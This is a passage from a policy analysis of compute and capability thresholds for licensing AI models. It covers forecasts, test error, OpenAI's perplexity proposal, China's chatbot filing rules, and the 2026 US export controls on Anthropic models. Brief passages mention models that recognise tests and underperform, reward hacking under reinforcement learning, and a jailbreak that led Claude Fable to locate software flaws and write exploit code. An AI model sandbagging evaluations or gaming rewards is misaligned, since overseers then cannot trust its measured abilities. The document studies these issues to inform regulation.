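| Forecast | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, around the start of 2027 | No figure | 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
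| Epoch AI, 2030 | No figure | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment soon stalls to one in which it booms. Both forecasts count only models notable enough for Epoch's database, so the true numbers could be higher. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their intervals. The test is less convincing because they had used data from those same years to build the forecast.

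The number of models each law covers will also differ from these totals. The EU's rules do not apply to models available only in China, for instance, and may not apply to image and video generators. But American thresholds that covered no released model in 2024 probably cover a few dozen now.

Evaluating every model above the EU threshold would be a lot of work for a small office. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that developers would release 32 new models above the threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If all of them were on sale in Europe and the unit did not grow, it would have about one new model per employee in 2026 and four for every three employees in 2028, plus the older models still in use.

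### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date because more models cross it as spending grows, and because models below it become more dangerous as methods improve. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second.

A fixed threshold stays at one number until somebody changes it. An indexed threshold changes at a set rate, for example by halving every eight months to follow improvements in training. A relative threshold depends on other models, and might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

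Suppose all three start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10<sup>27</sup>. Suppose also that the largest run then grows fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler give, and that the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every eight months.

| Type | Threshold after two years | Models as capable as the first ones covered | Number of new models covered each year |
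|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10<sup>26</sup> | Many escape | Rises |
| Indexed to better methods | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Still covered | Rises fastest |
| Relative to the largest run | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Most escape | Roughly steady |

After two years, the relative threshold is 128 times the indexed one. No single threshold can both keep the workload steady and continue to cover a given ability.

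A relative threshold suits a register meant to tell officials about the newest models. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. But one company's very large training run would raise the threshold for all its competitors, and a developer planning a model might not know whether the law would cover it. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time. Officials would also need to know about the largest run, which a company might keep secret.

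Hooker prefers a threshold that covers a set percentage of the models released each year, those ranked highest on an index that combines several measures of risk. This would reduce the dependence on compute. But it would cover the top few percent even in a year when every model was harmless, and exempt the rest even in a year when most were dangerous.

An indexed threshold suits a license meant to control a particular dangerous ability, though it would soon cover universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler add that the danger posed by an ability can change. If hospitals and banks learn to defend themselves against a certain level of cyberattack, models capable of such attacks pose less risk, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise.

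Existing laws leave changes to the threshold to people instead of a formula, and don't always make clear which way it should move. The EU's AI Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think the Act is meant to cover models at or above the current frontier, which would require raising the threshold as the frontier advances. Yet better algorithms are usually a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a given amount of compute, but doesn't change what a model trained with that amount can do.

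In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and may suggest criteria other than compute. The legislature would still have to pass any changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents. The group of experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had advised letting policymakers change both the numbers and "the metrics altogether".

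### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler mainly recommended using compute as a first filter and capability tests afterwards. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Officials would examine far fewer models than if they tested everything. The EU applies the same kind of filter to online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

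How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for registration because the main harm from including the wrong company is some unnecessary paperwork. It says governments should weigh the costs and benefits carefully before using such a threshold to restrict which models companies may release. On this reasoning, requiring registration at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is defensible, but reaching that threshold would be a poor reason by itself to refuse a license.

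Under the two-stage approach, testing can show that a harmless model above the threshold needs no special safeguards, but nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below it. If a licensing law started at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, a developer could use 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to distill a model that is very good at cyberattacks and lawfully release it the same day. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a partial remedy, because the Commission must first learn that a model is dangerous, which may happen only after people have started using it. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but officials would have to examine many more harmless ones.

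## Can tested capability mark the threshold?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The usual American compute threshold would miss all of those models. A threshold based on tested capability could cover a dangerous model however it was trained, and exempt harmless ones.

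Capability is much harder to measure than compute, though. To find out whether a model has an ability, a tester must give it a task, and if the model fails, either it can't do the task or the tester tested it badly.

### From a feared ability to a cutoff

Suppose a legislature wants to license models that could help a beginner break into a hospital's computers. Somebody has to define that ability precisely enough to test, for example as finding an unknown flaw in common hospital software and writing a program that exploits it. Nobody has finished this step for most of the dangers that worry legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology points out there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI that improves itself, or even cyber, chemical and biological capability. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law bases testing, whistleblower protection and liability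 on "severe risk", a term it never defines.

Testers then build tasks that stand in for the ability. They can't attack a real hospital, so they might set up 100 practice networks with known flaws. These may be easier to attack than a real hospital's network, because no security staff are watching, or harder, because there are no employees to phone and ask for a password.

Next, the testers need to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The legal concern is what an attacker could do with the model, so testers should try good instructions, hacking tools, long running times and, if the weights will be public, a version without refusals. If they put too little effort into this, a dangerous model can appear safe.

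Officials have to choose the cutoff by weighing the harm from extra attacks against the burden on the developer, which might be an hour of paperwork or the loss of a product. The test results alone don't determine the number, because a model that breaks into 50 of the 100 networks is hardly different from one that breaks into 48.

Finally, the law must say who runs the test and what happens after it. OpenAI's blueprint would have the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, develop its methods with the companies it tests, and CAISI could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new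 industry of private assessors.

### The levels developers already use

Companies have applied such cutoffs to their own models since 2023. The table compares two policies as of spring 2025.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "High" if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Threshold crossed if the model significantly helps someone with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, such weapons |
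| AI research | "High" if the model is like a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Threshold crossed if the model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release; at the higher "Critical" level, during development too | Stronger protection of the weights and stronger barriers to misuse |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer |

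Both policies define the levels in words, and company staff decide whether the test results amount to "meaningful" or "significant" help. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence.

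This is a sensible way for a company to handle doubt about its own product. It would be harder to write into a licensing law, because an official could refuse almost any advanced model on the grounds that "we can't rule it out", and the developer would have no way to prove the official wrong.

Anthropic has since added a more numerical measure. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, it used its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes the statistical method, called item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its simplest form:

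expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The method can estimate *C* even if each model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

Anthropic uses the index partly to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. One high score could come from a single successful training run, so a rule about acceleration would need scores from several models to be of much use.

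Outsiders can't easily check these figures. According to a companion profile, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

### The luck of the test

Any test is a sample of the tasks a model might face, so a model's score depends partly on luck. Suppose the law covers models that can do at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and officials give each model 100 of them. A model with a true success rate of 47 percent should be exempt. But its score would vary from one set of tasks to another, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.47 × 0.53), or about 5, so it would score 50 or more about three times in ten. A model with a true rate of 53 percent, which the law should cover, would score below 50 about one time in four.

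The table shows what officials could gain from a longer test or from a safety margin, which here means lowering the cutoff to 40.

| Test | Chance of covering a 35% model | Chance of covering a 47% model | Chance of covering a 53% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, cutoff 50% | Under 1% | 31% | 76% |
| 1,000 tasks, cutoff 50% | Under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| 100 tasks, cutoff 40% | 17% | 93% | Over 99% |

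Testing models on more tasks reduces both kinds of error. Adding a safety margin nearly eliminates the dangerous kind, in which a model above the intended line escapes the law, but the law then also covers most models just below the line and some well below it. Covering those models is easier to defend if they face a second, more careful test than if they are banned.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. If the 100 tasks are ten problems, each in ten slightly different versions, and a model solves either every version of a problem or none, the test is only as informative as one with ten tasks. The 47 percent model would then score at least 50 more than half the time.

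A developer could also have a model tested repeatedly to get a lower score. If the law allowed three separate tests and counted only the lowest score, the 53 percent model would fall below the threshold more than half the time. Officials would have to count every attempt, including tests on slightly altered versions of the same model.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the error but does not remove it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the law set a cutoff at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

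### When the score is wrong

Luck would average out over enough tasks. Other errors would remain however long the test was.

Tests become too easy as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020. GPT-3 got 43.9 percent right that year, GPT-4 got 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

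The same has happened to GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. PhD holders score about 65 percent in their own fields. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that all frontier models score between 91 and 95 percent, and that Claude Mythos Preview beat the next two by less than half a point, which is less than one question. In the index's formula, if *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent, and a model one unit more capable has an expected score of 73 percent. Going from three units above the test's difficulty to four raises the expected score only from 95 to 98 percent. A legal cutoff based on a test near its ceiling would treat very different models alike, so officials would need to keep writing harder tasks and work out how the new scores compare with the old.

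Questions also leak into training data. Suppose a model can do 40 percent of the tasks on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 20 of the questions were on a website that the developer used for training. The model gets those 20 right from memory and 32 of the other 80, for a score of 52. Removing exact copies of the questions wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared the words in training text with the words in benchmarks and found that scores depend partly on how closely they match. A model may therefore do better on a test because it has read a lot of text with similar vocabulary.

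If questions from a test of dangerous abilities leak into a model's training data, they mostly cause false alarms. A developer that wants to avoid regulation would prefer a low score, unlike one advertising its model. It could filter the tested topics out of the training data, which is welcome if this makes the model safer, but less so if the filtering only lowers the score.

Scores also depend on tools, computing and the number of attempts. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 25.4 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, without tools. With tools, the Heavy version, which runs several copies of the model together, reached 44.4 percent. A cutoff of 40 percent would have covered Grok 4 Heavy with tools but not Grok 4 without them. If a model succeeds at an attack 5 percent of the time, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent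 chance of at least one success, but a tester who gives the model one attempt per task will record 5 percent. Lawmakers would have to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much computing the cutoff assumes, and revise these assumptions as computing gets cheaper.

A model can also improve after the test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares three versions of one model, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After pretraining, they predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Ten points is about nine months of progress at the company's usual rate. Anthropic made these improvements itself and could have retested each version. With an open-weight model, anyone who can afford the extra training could make similar improvements, and officials might never learn of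 them.

Because models sometimes recognize a test and may underperform on it, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing models by how well they predict text, which is what perplexity measures. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

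Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They propose an agreement among companies, but a law could use the same measure as a threshold.

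A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>))<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Suppose a model predicts each word of a four-word sentence and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

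Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which equals the model's loss. For this sentence it is about 1.39. OpenAI measured its models after pretraining, on computer code kept out of the training data. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Perplexity falls only from about 2.7 to 2.0 between GPT-3.5 and those future models.

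Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, looked at OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

As a threshold, perplexity has advantages over compute and ordinary benchmarks. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training methods. Testers don't need to find the right instructions or tools, and they can measure it before the developer has finished the model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

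There is also some evidence that a model's loss tracks its ability. Du (2024) tested models of seven sizes, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of task. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, and some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level. But all the models used the same training text, architecture and method of dividing text into tokens, whereas rival companies differ in all three.

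The level at which a new ability will appear is also unknown in advance. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would come at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator would therefore have little basis for choosing between a threshold of 0.72 and one of 0.70.

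### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much this can matter.

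| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test. Even the way a company divides text into tokens can change it. Suppose another company's model treats the same four-word sentence as two longer tokens and also gives the whole sentence a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity is the square root of 256, which is 16 instead of 4, although it predicted the sentence just as well. Measuring loss per character would correct this problem, but other differences would remain. Because each company measures loss on its own code, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how steeply the curves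 fall but not the numbers themselves.

A limit on pretraining would still push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward in ways its developer did not intend.

Pachocki anticipated much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki's own essay names: the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to tests officials could act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Pachocki also wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's table therefore rules out perplexity as the only threshold, but it is a much weaker argument against using perplexity as one of several.

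Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity score. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and hold them in reserve, so capability could jump if the limit were lifted or broken. They still support the proposal, provided an outside body judges compliance, and would prefer it to limit research on training methods as well.

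Different measures have also disagreed about when progress sped up. Epoch AI's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, but the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026, loss fell sharply without a matching break in the general capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output. A law that relied on only one of these measures would have missed an acceleration that the other detected.

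Kaplan would instead track a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than the probability a model assigns to the next token. But they bring back the problems of building test tasks, getting a model's best performance and choosing a cutoff.

### Public and secret tests

A regulator that publishes its test lets developers train on it, or train a model to fail it. If the regulator keeps the test secret, as the US National Security Agency does with its classified cyber benchmark, developers can't contest the questions.

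Errors in a test can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. People could find the faulty questions in MMLU because the test is public. Suppose a secret test has the same share of errors, and the examiners mark correct answers to faulty questions as wrong. A model that really solves 53 percent of the tasks would score about 49.6 percent and fall below a cutoff of 50 percent. Its developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else could check. Faulty answer keys can also work against a developer, for instance if a task counts as a successful attack when the model has only crashed the program.

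Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing begins. If the model runs on the developer's computers, officials have to send the questions there, and the company could record them. Officials would need to run the model on their own machines or use each set of questions only once.

A regulator could publish its definition of the ability, the scoring rules, the permitted tools, the error rates and some sample tasks, while keeping the live tasks secret. If a developer appealed, independent experts with security clearance could examine the tasks and the model's answers on its behalf. The regulator could publish most tasks after retiring them, except those that would help someone build a weapon or attack a system that nobody has repaired.

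OpenAI's perplexity test uses the company's private code, so it has the weaknesses of a secret test without an official examiner. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all frontier developers. The dataset would have to stay secret, and it would have to include more than code if the law was concerned with biology.

### What would justify trusting a cutoff

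People trust measurements of a liquid's flash point because different laboratories get nearly the same result. AI capability tests could be checked in the same way, by having several teams test the same models independently and publishing how often they place a model on the same side of the cutoff. If skilled teams often disagreed, a developer could fairly argue that its model's classification depended on who tested it.

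The teams could all agree and still be measuring the wrong thing, so officials would also want evidence that models above the cutoff help people do harm in a way that models below it don't. For biology, this could come from trials in which novices use the models to attempt safe laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to do harm. For cyberattacks, officials could compare scores with what the same models later did in real incidents.

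Officials should record how much each model's score rises in the year after its test, as users find better tools and methods. If users regularly raise scores by ten points, the cutoff needs a margin of at least ten points. Collecting this data would be fairly cheap, because officials could start by retesting models already on the market.

Finally, the testers should show that they can find a deliberately hidden ability. An independent group could train some models in a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, hide the skill, and mix these models with ordinary ones. Finding the skill in all 30 of the altered models would be encouraging, but testers who miss one model in ten would still do that about 4 percent of the time. To be similarly confident that they miss fewer than one in 100, they would need about 300 successes in a row. Nobody has 300 models known to be capable of helping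 to start a pandemic, so for the worst dangers officials would have to rely on stand-ins and leave a wide margin for error.

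## What happened when China and the United States controlled releases

China and the United States have both controlled AI releases without waiting for highly reliable tests. Since 2023, China has required companies to file public chatbots with the authorities. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on voluntary testing on June 2, 2026, and ten days later export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline.

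### China's filing system

China's rules for AI grew out of its control of the internet. In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, began requiring companies to file algorithms, such as those that recommend videos or rank search results, if the service using them could sway public opinion or mobilize people. This is registration, because the service can launch before the company files. The company has ten working days after launch to submit a description of the algorithm and its own assessment of the risks. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept the filing, or to refuse it and explain why.

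Generative AI services face a second, stricter procedure under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. If a service is open to the Chinese public and could sway opinion, the company must assess the service's security as well as file its algorithm. Officially this is also a filing, but in practice it works as model approval. The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, officials test the model themselves, and the company can't release the chatbot to the public until the CAC accepts the filing.

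Whether the measures apply depends on who a model is offered to, regardless of what it can do. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore give its own engineers a model that is very good at cyberattacks without filing anything, while a much weaker chatbot on a news site would need approval. Businesses that build on a model the CAC has already accepted usually go through a lighter local registration.

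TC260-003, a technical standard published in February 2024, set out what the company must test. A national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The company writes three banks of questions, draws a sample from each and checks the model's answers.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
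| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

The general questions must cover 31 risks. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of people's rights. The third bank contains ordinary questions about topics like China's political system, history and culture. Without it, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that touched on politics.

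A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 general questions and still pass. The standard therefore also requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which companies use to filter the model's inputs and outputs. None of the three tests measures whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a pathogen.

The CAC publishes a list of the services it has accepted. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It shows when the CAC accepted each service but not when the company applied, so readers can't use it to work out the average wait. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. It passed on the second attempt, after some guesswork, and the whole process took months.

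China's government put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but by the start of 2026 it had enacted only narrower legislation. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision for AI. It leaves the details of filing to measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

### What China's experience shows

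China accepted 238 services in a year, or between four and five a week. Kumar and Manning expected only 32 new models above the EU's compute threshold in the whole of 2026. A determined government can evidently process that many applications. But the CAC's test is much easier to run than a capability evaluation. An official can judge a chatbot's answer about a political event in seconds, while testing whether a model can attack a hospital's network takes specialists, equipment and days of work.

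The wait of several months does not seem to have stopped Chinese developers from making strong models, perhaps partly because the filing rules do not cover most of their work. A company can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without filing, so only the Chinese public has to wait. Requiring a license for training or internal use could slow development far more.

Opponents of licensing in the United States cite China mainly as a warning about speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Chinese government can veto both AI products and their output. It argues that any government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first and later become a way to restrict speech.

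China's experience shows that official approval can be an effective tool of censorship. It is weaker evidence that approval leads to censorship, because the CAC was controlling online speech long before it reviewed chatbots, and a purpose of the rules from the beginning was to control what chatbots say. A review limited by statute to cyberattack and biological weapons would not begin with that purpose, but its officials would still have leverage over the companies, which their government could use to get other things it wanted.

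### Mythos and the June executive order

The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding flaws in software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

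Officials then spent weeks drafting a response, and consulted Anthropic among others. In an early draft, they asked for access to advanced models 90 days before release, but they cut this to about a month in the final version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a four-part process.

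1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
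3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may then be the only ones with access to the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

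Participation is voluntary. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, and it provides no appeal for a developer who disagrees with the NSA.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether the secret benchmark will cover their model, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. It also expects foreign developers to hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of several models on federal computers could also attract attackers, an objection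 critics also raise to a register.

Much of the order is about defense rather than release. It told the Treasury to work with companies to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It told other agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are close to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Funding was less certain because the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027.

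### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work.

Three days later, on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disagreed with it that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

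The rule applied only to foreigners, and American citizens could still lawfully have used the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone worldwide.

Anthropic described the reason for the controls more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

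If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government's case is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written soon after the letter, notes that officials had not published the order or their reasons. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters privately to chip exporters, but Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented.

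The controls ended in stages. On June 26 a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and gave the same permission to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. The license requirement had lasted 18 days, and Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

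In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. DW reports that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, tied the end of the controls to several promises from Anthropic, such as proactively looking for and addressing security risks. Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. It described this as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it isn't clear how much the government obtained through the controls.

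The episode showed that officials can take a model off the market very quickly if its weights are on the developer's computers, even without a register like Hadfield's. They could not have done the same with an open-weight model.

Testing before release can miss weaknesses. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others for weeks before launching Fable, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The government recalled the model three days after release because another company had found a jailbreak. A licensing authority would therefore need a rule for what to do when someone finds a weakness after release.

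No such rule existed in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The technique from the Amazon report would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A government could adopt the scheme, but these companies sell the models or run them for customers, so officials would want to decide themselves what score justifies a recall.

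### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, which it had already shown to the government. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also did not want government reviews like this to become normal in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

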